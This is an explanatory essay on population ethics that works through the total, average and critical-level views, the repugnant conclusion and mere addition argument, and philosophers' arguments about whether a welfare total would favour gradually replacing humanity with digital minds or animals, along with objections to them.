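# Would a welfare total favour replacing humanity? Gradual population transition and the repugnant conclusion

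## What a welfare total measures, and what counts as replacement

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many beings will live, and which ones, such as whether to have another child or how much to spend on limiting climate change. Some moral theories judge a state of the world by adding up how well every life in it goes. This total doesn't show whose lives they are. If another kind of being could produce a larger total than humans do from the same land, energy and materials, these theories seem to imply that the world would be better with those beings in humanity's place.

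The idea that such a change might be welcome is decades old. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a later paper about human extinction, credits the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1994) with suggesting that artificial successors to human beings could be desirable. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller later argued explicitly that humanity should make way for artificial creatures with better lives. The successors in such an argument could also be biological, because what matters is how much welfare they would have.

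### Welfare and its zero point

Welfare is how well a life goes for the being who lives it. Hilary Greaves's survey *Population axiology* treats a person's welfare level as an index of how good or bad a state of affairs is for that person. The literature normally gives one number to a whole lifetime and assumes that differences between these numbers are meaningful, so that one gain in welfare can be twice the size of another.

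Adding lives together also requires a zero point. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga call a life neutral if the person living it would find it no better and no worse than a life with no experiences. Philosophers conventionally set the welfare of such a life at zero. A life above this level is good for the person living it, or "worth living", and a life below it is bad for them.

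The position of the zero, or neutral level, can change which population has the higher welfare total. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, compares a world of 100 people at welfare 10 with a world of 200 people at welfare 5. Each contains 1,000 units, so on a simple sum they are equally good. Suppose the neutral level is actually two points higher. The smaller world then contains 100 lives at 8, or 800 units, and the larger one 200 lives at 3, or 600. The smaller world now ranks higher, although nobody's life has changed. If the neutral level were instead two points lower than first assumed, the larger world would rank higher. A ranking by average welfare would stay the same in both cases, because people in the smaller world are five points better off wherever the zero lies.

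### A better outcome and a duty to produce it

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. An outcome here is the whole history of a world, so its population is everyone who ever lives there, including people in the past. Greaves adds that the literature usually describes outcomes only by the number of people and their welfare levels, and assumes that anything else that might have value, such as desert or a shared culture, is equal. This simplification is harmless for most purposes but less so here, because the end of humanity might well end human culture too, and a comparison of welfare levels includes that loss only to the extent that it makes somebody's life go worse.

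Ranking outcomes is also different from prescribing actions. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Derek Parfit (1986) explained that by calling one outcome worse than another he did not mean "morally worse", a term that applies to agents and their acts. An outcome is worse in his sense if, for example, more people suffer or die young, so an earthquake can make the outcome worse even though no one has done wrong.

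Deriving a duty from the ranking requires a further theory. The most direct is consequentialism, which holds that what anyone ought to do depends only on how good the consequences would be. Other moral theories may add limits such as side-constraints, which forbid certain acts (killing an innocent person, say) even when they would lead to a better outcome, or prerogatives, which permit people to give extra weight to their own lives and projects. Greaves argues that these limits cannot plausibly be so severe that the overall good has no bearing on what people ought to do, though she notes that a few philosophers, including Philippa Foot and John Taurek, have rejected this widely held view.

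A person can reject the claim that humanity ought to make way for something else by denying that the outcome would be better. They can also accept that it would be better but deny that anyone has a duty, or even permission, to bring it about. Shiller calls replacement the good and decent thing for the species to do, but does not say whether it is an obligation. He allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have human children.

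### Three formulas

Let N be the number of lives in an outcome and Q their average welfare. The three axiologies that matter most for what follows have simple formulas:

- On the total view, the value of an outcome is N × Q, which is just the sum of everyone's welfare.
- On the average view, its value is Q, and the number of lives makes no difference in itself.
- On a critical-level view, its value is N × (Q − α), where α is a fixed level of welfare, normally above zero, that a new life must exceed before it makes the outcome better.

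The total view is the critical-level view with the critical level, α, set at zero. Suppose five people have lifetime welfare of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and α is 3.

| Outcome | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five people | 30 | 6 | 15 |
| The five, plus a sixth at welfare 2 | 32 | 5.33 | 14 |
| The five, plus a sixth at welfare 4 | 34 | 5.67 | 16 |
| Four of the five, with someone at 12 where the person at 10 was | 32 | 6.4 | 17 |

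A sixth person at welfare 2 has a life worth living, and on the total view adding them makes the outcome better by 2. On the critical-level view, adding them makes the outcome worse, because 2 is below the critical level of 3. The feature of this view that newcomers find oddest is that a life can be good for the person who has it and still make the outcome worse. A sixth person at welfare 4 is above the critical level but still lowers the average.

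All three values rise in the last row, which can be read in two ways. The best-off member of the group may have a welfare level of 12 instead of 10, or she may never exist and someone else may live in her place at 12. The formulas give the same values in both cases because their only input is a list of welfare levels. The average and critical-level views therefore share the indifference to identity that people often think is peculiar to the total view.

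The total, critical-level and average views differ in whether the value of adding a person depends on the other people who ever live. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call an axiology additive if each life contributes to the value of the world independently of the other lives in it. The total and critical-level views are additive, so anyone using either to compare two futures can ignore the lives that both contain, including those of everyone who has already died. The average view counts those lives, so whether adding a person at welfare 5 improves the world depends partly on the welfare of people who died long ago, such as medieval peasants.

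### Why numbers change the problem

When the same number of lives will exist whatever anyone does, these formulas rank outcomes the same way. With N fixed, N × Q and N × (Q − α) go up exactly when Q goes up. Most everyday moral thinking is about fixed groups, so the views it produces don't help us choose between the formulas.

*The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts choices by whether they affect who exists and how many people exist. A Same People Choice affects neither. For example, someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, but the child would have existed anyway. A Same Number Choice affects only who exists, as when a girl of 14 has a baby now instead of waiting several years and having a different child with a better start in life. A Different Number Choice affects both. For Same Number Choices, Parfit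 suggested a principle that many people find easy to accept, that it would be worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. He stated it for people. If it also holds for beings of any kind, it favours replacing future humans one for one with happier successors.

Successors would be unlikely to arrive in equal numbers, though, and when numbers vary the total and average views can easily disagree. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people, each at welfare 1. We can either raise all of them to 2 or leave them as they are and create some number of new people at 1.5. Raising everyone adds ten billion units to the total, so the total view favours creating people once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. The average view favours raising everyone however many newcomers there are, because the average of a population with members at 1 and 1.5 is always below 2.

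### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view takes such a trade to its limit. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg, 2019) reproduces Parfit's original formulation. It says that however excellent the lives of ten billion or more people are, we can imagine a far bigger population that would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living". Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion because most people find it hard to accept.

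Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of one trillion units. A trillion people at welfare 1 have the same total, and two trillion have twice as much, so on the total view the world of two trillion is better. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. However good the lives in the smaller world are, a large enough population with much lower welfare will have a higher total, provided that its welfare level stays above zero.

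Parfit labelled the excellent world A and the enormous one Z. He pictured life in Z as painless and drab, with nothing to enjoy but "muzak and potatoes", and he compared the total to milk, the greatest mass of which might be in a vast heap of bottles holding one drop each. *Population Ethics* reports that some philosophers reply that a life with no goods beyond these would not be worth living. If so, the picture makes Z look worse than the definition permits. That is a fair objection to the illustration but not to the conclusion, because the total view has the same implication for any welfare level above neutral.

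Parfit also rejected the defence that nobody could build Z. He accepted that the world's limited resources rule it out in practice. But he argued that a theory has a serious problem if the outcome it ranks best would be terrible, whether or not that outcome is feasible, because anyone who held the theory would have to regret being unable to bring it about.

Parfit also compared Z to Robert Nozick's earlier example of a "utility monster", a creature that gains more happiness from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Nozick used the example to object to utilitarianism, since the greatest sum of happiness would come from giving the creature everything. Parfit observed that Z is another sort of utility monster, in which the larger total comes from the number of lives rather than the quality of one life. The case for replacing humanity likewise has two forms, since the successors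 could have either far better lives than humans or barely good lives in vast numbers.

Giving up the total view does not guarantee avoiding the repugnant conclusion. *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius and Andersson, 2022) describes it as a problem for moral theories well beyond total utilitarianism. Parfit also reached it by a separate argument that starts from the mere addition of people with good lives.

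### Replacement, and extinction with nothing after it

In replacement, a population disappears and other beings use the resources that would have sustained it. In plain extinction, nobody comes afterwards. The difference in value between the two is enormous on the total view, because plain extinction would forfeit all the lives that a very large future could contain. Greaves and Ord write that the continuation and expansion of humanity are extremely important on the total view, but matters of relative indifference on the average view. Tarsney and Thomas cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation which settled the stars could support at least 10^32 human lives of a century each, or 10^52 subjectively similar lives in the form of computer simulations.

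But on the total view, extinction is bad because of the welfare that would be missing, and successors could supply that welfare. On Bostrom's figures they might supply far more, since the simulated lives outnumber the biological ones by a factor of 10^20. Replacement can therefore look like an improvement on the total view, even though human extinction without successors looks like the worst of disasters.

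Three replacement scenarios will serve as test cases. In the most violent, someone or something kills every living human and successor beings take over. The total view counts these deaths as a loss because, as Parfit noted, when a person with a life worth living dies early, the sum of happiness is smaller than it would have been. If eight billion people each lost 40 units of welfare, the loss would be 320 billion units. That loss is large but finite, so successors would outweigh it if starting sooner let them produce more than 320 billion extra units.

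In gradual replacement, nobody dies prematurely. Human births fall, and successor beings take the place of humans over generations. Shiller has this kind of change in mind. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests either that a generation of successors follows the last human one or that humanity dies out gradually, with each generation significantly smaller than the one before. If each generation were half the size of the previous one, a population of eight billion would take 33 generations to disappear, or roughly a thousand years at thirty years per generation.

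In the remaining scenario, successor beings take over most of the world's resources, but a small human population, the remnant, continues permanently alongside them.

Moral opinions about these scenarios differ widely. The total measures only how much welfare each scenario contains, and in all of them a successor could add as much welfare as a human life would have. If only the total matters, is there any reason to keep the beings who are being replaced?

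## The argument for replacement by beings with better lives

Nozick's 1974 example of the utility monster already contains most of the argument for replacement by happier beings. The monster gains more welfare from each sacrifice people make to it than they lose, so the total keeps rising until they have nothing left. But Parfit found it difficult to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as that of the best-off humans, and for a long time there was no realistic candidate for such a being.

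Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that conscious or goal-directed computer programs could be such candidates. They find the word "monster" in "utility monster" insulting, so they use the term "super-beneficiary" for "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". A super-beneficiary differs from a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests would outweigh equally strong human ones. The argument for replacement doesn't need the controversial claim that successors would have such status, because it can count a successor's welfare the same as a human's and rely on there being more of it.

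### Why digital minds might get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways a digital mind might outdo a human, and several of them concern cost. Computer hardware may come to cost much less than keeping a brain and body alive, and software is easy to copy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, each unit of energy would support 120 times as much life.

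Speed does more to concentrate welfare in one digital mind than to increase the total. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. But running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least at first, and the same hardware could run two minds at the original speed.

Digital minds could also have better experiences than humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Boredom and tolerance also weaken human pleasures. Designers of digital minds could leave these mechanisms out, and perhaps make pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

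Some people think that welfare consists of getting what one wants, rather than of pleasure. If so, a designer could build a mind that wants only for at least fourteen stars to exist, and it would be satisfied forever using almost no resources. Many people would deny that this is a wonderful life, and some theories exclude such preferences as unreasonable. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could instead want love, knowledge and achievement, and find them in virtual reality using few resources. Objective list theories hold that such things are good for a person whatever their attitude to them. Digital minds might surpass humans by this standard too, for example by sustaining more and deeper friendships.

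Shulman and Bostrom consider the overall case fairly robust because it needs only some of these possibilities to work out. That is reasonable as far as engineering goes, but the possibilities are not independent. If welfare requires consciousness and machines can't be conscious, nearly all of them fail.

They also ask how welfare changes with the size of a mind. If welfare grows faster than the resources a mind needs, a few giant minds give the largest total. If it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds do. It would be something of a coincidence if the best size were exactly human. The argument below is about successors whose individual lives are much better than ours.

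### Shiller's argument in steps

Shulman and Bostrom themselves favour a future that humans and digital minds share. Shiller had argued for replacement three years earlier, in 2017, and his reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way.
2. They will be able to give these minds significantly better lives than human beings have.
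3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy, materials and effort that sustain humans could sustain artificial creatures more efficiently.
4. If a sacrifice that is small by comparison would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will belong to them. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
5. Making the change would not cost existing people too much.
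6. Therefore, once such creatures are possible, we should bring about human extinction and devote our resources to them.

The traits in the first premise include consciousness, love, creativity, free will in whatever sense humans have it, and religious insight. Shiller assumes, without trying to prove it, that artificial minds could have all of these. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) defends the bolder claim that language models equipped to observe, remember and plan already have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious. Shiller's argument requires future systems to have a great deal of welfare, even if current ones have none.

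He bases the second premise on human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. People age and fall ill, want things they can't have, and are often cruel to one another. An artificial creature need not have any of these problems.

The third premise, scarcity, turns an argument for creating happy beings into an argument for ending humanity. With unlimited resources, we could create the successors and keep having human children. When resources are limited, each human life uses some that could have supported a better life.

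None of the premises gives humans a special role, and in a footnote Shiller extends the argument to other animals. He finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the planet's resources for artificial creatures, which would also end the suffering of wild animals. Readers drawn to replacing humanity because humans are destructive may want to consider whether they accept this too.

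Shiller compares his argument to Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, according to which parents should select, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the principle seems to favour the artificial child. Jackson and Williams (2021) call applying the principle to human reproduction extremely controversial, but report that some scholars think it suits the creation of robots better. Shiller prefers his own principle because it covers every later generation. If the successors could keep a utopia going indefinitely, the reasons for creating them would be much stronger than reasons based on the interests of one generation of children.

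His conclusion is more limited than the phrase "bring about human extinction" suggests. He rules out force and suicide, leaves open whether anyone has an obligation to do this, and requires that humanity be able to die out in relative comfort. He suggests that the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny for company.

### From not harming the future to improving it

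The argument's main moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle. Shiller derives it from the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which people find much harder to reject. This forbids us to improve our own well-being if future generations would lose far more than we gain, again even if our choice affects who will exist. His example is climate change. A polluting economy may change who meets and has children, so the people who later suffer from the pollution might not have existed without it. Most of us still think it wrong to pollute for a small gain.

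Shiller then looks for a difference between harming the future and failing to improve it. One candidate is the distinction between doing and allowing, on which causing a bad result is worse than letting it happen, but he considers this highly suspect. Another is that we may not lower people's well-being but don't have to raise it. But when a choice determines who exists, it doesn't raise or lower any particular future person's well-being, because each option leads to a different group of people. We can only compare a better-off group with a worse-off one. Shiller argues that if this comparison gives us a reason to avoid the worse future, it gives us an equal reason to choose the better one.

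One could try to restore the difference by treating the future we are already heading for as a baseline. It would then be wrong to make things worse than the baseline, but permissible to leave them as they are. Shiller answers that there may be no such baseline when the future depends so heavily on our choices.

This is a strong argument against anyone who accepts the Nonmaleficence Principle in full, but one could accept what the principle implies about climate change without accepting the rest. Perhaps we wrong future people only if we leave them with less than a decent life. Severe climate change would do that to many of them, whereas having human children who live well would not, even if artificial children could have lived far better. This view relies on a threshold of welfare, so it doesn't depend on the difference between acting and allowing. However, it permits us to reduce future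 lives from excellent to merely decent for a trivial benefit to ourselves, which Shiller's principle forbids and many people would find selfish.

Shiller's second argument for the Beneficence Principle is that nearly every important policy will harm the future in some ways and help it in others. If only harms counted, we could hardly do anything, so benefits must have some weight. This doesn't show that benefits and harms have equal weight, since a person might count a benefit at a tenth of a harm of the same size and still approve of many policies with mixed effects. Such a discount wouldn't necessarily block replacement, though. If a successor had a hundred times the welfare of a human, a tenth of its welfare would still be ten times the human's.

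The Beneficence Principle applies when the sacrifice required of us is *comparatively* small. If that means small next to the gain, even a terrible sacrifice could qualify when the gain is enormous, and the principle would demand far more than most people think morality can. Shiller's requirement of relative comfort avoids this result, but the argument then depends on how much people would lose if human generations came to an end, and he says little about that beyond the point about company.

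Shiller recognises that many readers will reject the conclusion and may treat the argument as a reductio of its assumptions. If the conclusion is absurd and the reasoning is valid, at least one assumption must be false. He suggests three ways to challenge the assumptions. One could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. He calls this very reasonable but precarious, because it leaves the moral question unanswered and a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt. One could hold that we owe future generations very little, which he considers an extreme view with few adherents. Or one could claim that something valuable about humans is irreplaceable. He rejects naturalness as a candidate because he thinks treating it as a chief virtue is ad hoc. *Eigenism* (2026) offers a different candidate, on which the value of new lives depends partly on how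 they relate to the pattern of life that already exists.

### One human for ten happier beings

In 2024 the philosopher Frank Hong stated the case for replacement in a form that can be tested against each theory of value. He assumed that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. His principle of beneficent replacement holds that exchanging one happy human for ten such beings makes a population better, no matter who else is in it.

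The argument starts with a world of 100 humans, each at welfare 1. Each step exchanges one human for ten successors, until no humans remain. An exchange is a comparison between two possible worlds, one of which contains ten successors where the other contains a human, so it doesn't mean that someone dies.

Prioritarianism holds that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. A common formula adds up the square roots of individuals' welfare, so that going from 1 to 2 counts for more than going from 100 to 101.

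| Exchanges | Humans | Successors | Total welfare | Average welfare | Sum of square roots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 1,099 | 10.1 | 199 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 50,050 | 91 | 5,050 |
| 99 | 1 | 990 | 99,001 | 99.9 | 9,901 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

All three measures rise at every exchange. The total rises because each exchange removes 1 unit of welfare and adds 1,000. The average rises because each exchange adds a net 999 units and nine lives, or 111 units per extra life, and the average in this world can never exceed 100. It still rises if we include people who lived in the past, as long as none of them had a welfare level above 100.

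The prioritarian result is the surprising one, because prioritarians give priority to the worse off and humans are much worse off than the successors. Prioritarians would still rather give a unit of welfare to a human at 1, which adds about 0.41 to the sum of square roots, than to a successor at 100, which adds only 0.05. But each exchange replaces a whole human life, which contributes 1 to the sum, with ten successor lives, which contribute 10 each. The exchange therefore still counts as a gain, though of 99 rather than the 999 it adds to total welfare.

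Making the formula more protective of humans doesn't stop it from favouring replacement. Hong considers a view on which welfare beyond the human maximum counts for nothing. If our happy human is already at that maximum, each successor counts for as much as she does, so ten of them count for more. The capped view favours the successors here only because there are more of them, and it would be indifferent to a one-for-one exchange. More generally, any formula that adds up individual lives, gives every good life some positive value and never counts a better life for less will favour trading one human for ten happier beings.

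Someone who accepts each exchange must also assume transitivity to conclude that the last world, which has no humans, is better than the first. Transitivity is the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone using one of the three formulas doesn't need the intermediate steps, because 100,000 is more than 100. The sequence matters more for people who have no formula in mind but would be happy to see one human life in a large population replaced by ten wonderful lives. They may find that they have no principled place to stop.

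One way to resist the argument is to give up transitivity, but few people would want to call A better than B, B better than C, and C at least as good as A. A less drastic response is to deny that every exchange improves the world. Beneficent replacement applies to *any* population, so a single exception would make it false, and the obvious place to look for one is near the end, when few humans remain. Additive axiologies rule out such an exception because the value a life contributes doesn't depend on which other lives exist. If the first exchange improves the world, so does the hundredth. On the average view, a life's contribution does depend on other lives, but replacing a human with a being whose life is better always raises the average. Hong's own solution uses a different kind of dependence to preserve a place for humanity.

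### Imperfect lives and improved humans

The formulas assume that the successors' lives are much better. One objection is that imperfection is part of what makes human life good. People value achievements because they are hard and might have failed, and a creature that got everything it wanted might be happy but have a rather empty life.

Shiller accepts that a good life may need obstacles, but he doubts that humans happen to have the ideal number. We don't think ourselves lucky to be vulnerable to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that financial security will mean more to them later. If some imperfections do make life better, designers could include those and leave out the rest. They could even create beings whose insecurities usually keep them from finding the romantic love they look for, if that turned out to be good for them.

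A critic might say that overcoming a limitation means less if someone chose it to be overcome. That would be a serious problem if the successors set their own limits, as climbers do when they refuse to use oxygen. But limits that a designer built in would be as external to the successors as human limits are to us. Learning that somebody had selected their difficulties might still change how the successors felt about them. It is hard to say whether this would make their lives worse, and Shiller's reply doesn't settle it.

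A more practical objection is that we could use the same technology to improve humans. If medicine can cure ageing and reduce cruelty, it might close the gap in welfare without replacing anyone. Shiller thinks it will be easier to start from scratch, because human traits come from complicated interactions between genes and environment, and removing a bad trait may cause problems elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expect large changes to a human brain to be expensive, and think the most radical ones might destroy a person's identity or parts of human nature that we value.

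These forecasts about technology could be wrong, but Shiller would still have the argument from resources. Even perfectly happy humans need food and space for their bodies, and the same resources might support many more artificial beings. Improving humans would therefore remove the successors' advantage in quality of life but not their advantage in number. To remove that too, people would have to change so much, perhaps by moving their minds onto computers, that it would be unclear whether humanity had been replaced.

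### Better than what?

In every comparison so far, humanity could have continued and done well without being replaced. Lavazza and Vilaça start from a situation in which Earth has become completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. They propose silicon-based successors that would inherit human-like ways of thinking. People would give an artificial intelligence system extensive knowledge and the behavioural dispositions typical of human beings, without uploading anyone's mind.

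These successors need not be super-beneficiaries. Suppose a future with humans would contain 100 units of welfare, a future with modest successors 60, and an empty future none. Replacing a humanity that could have survived would lose 40 units, but creating the same successors when humanity is certain to die out anyway would gain 60. In reply to critics, Lavazza and Vilaça stress that they don't want to create successors to speed up extinction on the ground that humans are imperfect. One can consistently agree with them and reject Shiller's conclusion.

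In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler objects that their proposal accepts human extinction too quickly, and that the effort would be better spent on preventing it, including through work on AI safety. Erler adds that this insurance policy might fail in one of the disasters it is meant to cover. A hostile superintelligence that destroyed humanity might well interfere with the successors too. A friendly system strong enough to prevent this would presumably also have been strong enough to save the humans.

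Lavazza and Vilaça rightly reply that people can work on prevention and successors at the same time, but the two projects would compete for money and talent, so the question is which adds more. With the figures above and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the expected value of the future is 90 without further action. A perfectly reliable plan for successors would raise it to 96, because it adds 60 units in the one case in ten where humanity dies out. Spending the same resources on prevention would do better only if it cut the risk to below 4 per cent. Erler's criticism is therefore strongest if extinction is fairly easy to prevent, or if the successors would have little welfare. Erler doubts that successors without consciousness would have much value, and if they had none, the plan would add nothing to the expected value of the future.

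The choice of baseline affects whether the total view favours replacement only if the successors would produce less welfare than humanity. If they would produce 100,000 units, as in the last row of Hong's sequence, the total view ranks their future above both the human future and an empty one. It therefore favours replacement whether or not humanity is doomed, although replacement is easier to accept if humanity is doomed.

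Shulman and Bostrom also consider the case where super-beneficiaries already exist when people ask what to do. A simple utilitarian would then have to give them everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has used a similar prospect to argue that humans have a moral reason not to create posthumans, since such beings could have stronger claims to resources than we do. But Agar's reason may hold only from a human point of view. If the aim is the greatest total welfare, we should create super-beneficiaries precisely because they would make better use of the resources.

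## How the repugnant conclusion becomes a route to replacement

Hong's successors each had a far better life than the human they replaced, but the total view doesn't require that to favour replacement. Beings with much worse lives than ours could still produce a larger total if they needed so few resources that enough of them could be sustained.

Suppose the world has one trillion units of some resource, such as energy. It could use them to support either a billion humans or 100 trillion small minds:

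| | Humans | Small minds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of lives | 1 billion | 100 trillion |
| Welfare per life | 100 | 0.01 |
| Resources per life | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Total resources | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Welfare per unit of resource | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total welfare | 100 billion | 1 trillion |

A small mind has one ten-thousandth of a human's welfare but uses only one hundred-thousandth of the resources, so the same resources produce ten times as much welfare. When resources are fixed, the total view favours whichever beings get the most welfare from each unit. These could be super-beneficiaries, who each have very high welfare, or small minds, which each need very few resources. If a small mind used 0.1 units instead of 0.01, only ten trillion of them could exist, and their total welfare would equal the human total.

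The average view ranks the human world higher, since average welfare falls from 100 to 0.01. Prioritarianism favours the small minds even more strongly than the total view does. On the square-root formula, each human contributes 10 and each small mind 0.1, so the sums are 10 billion and 10 trillion. The small minds' sum is a thousand times larger because spreading welfare thinly over many lives increases a sum of square roots.

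In *Eigenism*, Dan Hendrycks gives an AI version of the repugnant conclusion. He compares a world of a billion humans living joyful, fulfilled lives with a world of a hundred trillion AIs that have just enough minor comforts to prefer being switched on to being switched off. Hendrycks thinks utilitarianism seems to demand the world of AIs, and he takes this as a reason to prefer his own theory. He adds that the transition to AIs need not be violent, since people might stand by while economic forces eroded human influence.

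He infers that the AIs' total welfare is larger because there are so many of them, but their number alone doesn't establish this. With 100,000 AIs for every human, the AIs' total is larger only if each AI has more than a hundred-thousandth of a human's welfare. A life barely worth living might contain less than that.

### Mice, insects and AI systems

In *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, O'Brien (2024) calls the rate at which a species turns resources into welfare its "efficiency of welfare production". He argues that some animals are probably more efficient than humans, and his main example is the mouse. A person eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one person's food could feed 600 mice. Even if a person enjoyed a meal 100 times as much as a mouse did, giving the food to mice would produce six times as much pleasure.

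O'Brien thinks the real difference in pleasure is much smaller. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated the range between the best and worst feelings various animals can have. It put the range for pigs at slightly over half the human one, and for chickens at a third. On this basis O'Brien assumes a quarter for mice. If mice also feel pleasure a quarter as intensely as people do, 600 mice have 150 times as much pleasure as the one person whose food they eat.

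Since mice live for about two years and people for about 80, a single mouse life would contain roughly 1/160 as much welfare as a human life. Their shorter lives wouldn't make mice an inefficient way to produce welfare, because new mice would replace those that died.

These figures are rough. We can't infer how happy an animal usually is from the range of its feelings, and food is only one of the resources needed to keep mice well. O'Brien uses mice as an illustration and expects some other species to be more efficient.

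"Animal-Z" is his name for a world with a vast population of simple animals whose lives are barely worth living. It can be reached by small steps, each of which raises total welfare. Two million chimpanzees have a higher total than a million humans if each chimpanzee is more than half as happy as a human. Four million dogs have a higher total still if each is more than half as happy as a chimpanzee. The series could end with trillions of barely sentient oysters.

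Many defenders of the total view have taken some comfort in thinking that nobody could create Parfit's world Z. O'Brien explains why this comfort is more justified for humans than for animals. Earth probably can't support a trillion people, since most estimates of its capacity lie between 8 and 16 billion. Crowding might also lower average welfare enough to reduce the total. And a government that forced people to have more children would make them unhappy and violate their autonomy.

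Using small animals largely avoids these problems. Farmers already raise tens of billions of chickens and hundreds of billions of crustaceans a year, and controlling how mice breed doesn't override anyone's plans to have children. O'Brien concedes that many farmed animals may have lives that are not worth living, so little follows from the numbers alone. He also concedes that most people would never agree to create animal-Z. Still, anyone who accepts the total view would have a reason to move the world some way towards animal-Z.

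Humans would survive at first, but only as many as were needed to look after the mice. Machines might later take over that job. Digital minds could also produce welfare more efficiently than any animal. O'Brien expects these minds to be modelled on animals rather than, as one might hope, on humans, because simpler brains should be easier to replicate. But a simpler mind may also have less welfare, so being easier to replicate doesn't necessarily make it more efficient.

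A different theory of welfare could reverse the ranking of mice and humans. If philosophy and great music contribute enormously to welfare, humans might be the species that produces welfare most efficiently, and O'Brien thinks the total view would then favour covering the wilderness with people. But the total view could still favour replacing humans with digital minds that could enjoy the same things with fewer resources.

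Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, extends the argument to beings that may have no welfare. The title refers to the claim that, other things being equal, we should create a large population of insects instead of a small population of humans if the insects would have more pleasure in total. He then considers microscopic animals such as nematodes, which have about 300 neurons each. Even if they are very unlikely to be sentient, a large enough number of them could have more *expected* welfare than humans, which is the total welfare they would have if sentient multiplied by the probability that they are. Sebo calls this "Pascal's bugging".

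In the example at the start of this section, a one-in-ten chance that the small minds were sentient would reduce their expected total to 100 billion, the same as the human total. Doubts about sentience can therefore block replacement, but only until each mind needs so few resources that greater numbers make up for the doubt.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept these implications in theory. In practice, he thinks they probably don't have to favour creating insects over humans in the near future, because we know little about how to give insects good lives and because humanity's survival may be necessary for much greater welfare later, perhaps in vast solar-powered networks of artificial minds. Sebo recognises that this reasoning replaces one surprising conclusion with another. It gives humans priority now largely because of what they could create, so it doesn't guarantee them priority once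 their successors can manage without them.

### Adding people and levelling

All these arguments assume that we should add up welfare. Parfit's mere addition argument reaches a similar result from premises that many people accept without holding the total view. It compares possible populations, but it is easiest to follow as a series of changes over time.

Suppose ten people live at welfare 100. Ten more people are then added at welfare 50, without taking anything from the first ten. Redistribution then brings all twenty to 80. The original people lose 20 each and the newcomers gain 30 each, so the total rises from 1,500 to 1,600. The same two steps can be repeated. Each round adds as many people as already exist, at half their welfare, and then brings everyone to four-fifths of the welfare the existing people had before that round.

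| Rounds completed | People | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 64 | 2,560 |
| 3 | 80 | 51.2 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10.7 | 109,951 |
| 21 | about 21 million | 0.92 | about 19.3 million |

If every step is an improvement, or at least not a change for the worse, the last population is better than the first. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, checked the logic of a single round with a computer program for verifying proofs. They call the original population A, the population after the addition A+, and the levelled population B. Three claims all look plausible:

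- A+ is at least as good as A.
- B is better than A+.
- A is better than B.

The program confirmed that these claims contradict one another if betterness is transitive. Without transitivity, they are consistent.

Critics usually attack the claim about A+. The average view rejects it because average welfare falls from 100 to 75. Someone might also object to the new inequality, but Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, replies that the newcomers have no complaint, since they would otherwise not have existed. Parfit didn't allow the objection that the addition is bad because of where it leads. As Rocché reports in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, he thought that our belief about A+ must stand "without considering the rest of the argument".

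Parent and Benzmüller suggest weakening transitivity instead of abandoning it. The weaker condition would forbid only circles in which every outcome is strictly better than the next. Parfit's argument requires only that adding people doesn't make things worse, so his three claims don't form such a circle.

A variant in Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) blocks this way out. In population A, a million people have welfare 100. In A+, the same people have 101, and 99 million new people have 1. In Z, all 100 million have 3. Everyone who exists in A gains from the addition, so A+ seems strictly better than A. Z has a higher total, a higher average and more equality than A+. Also ranking A above Z would complete the circle that the weaker rule forbids.

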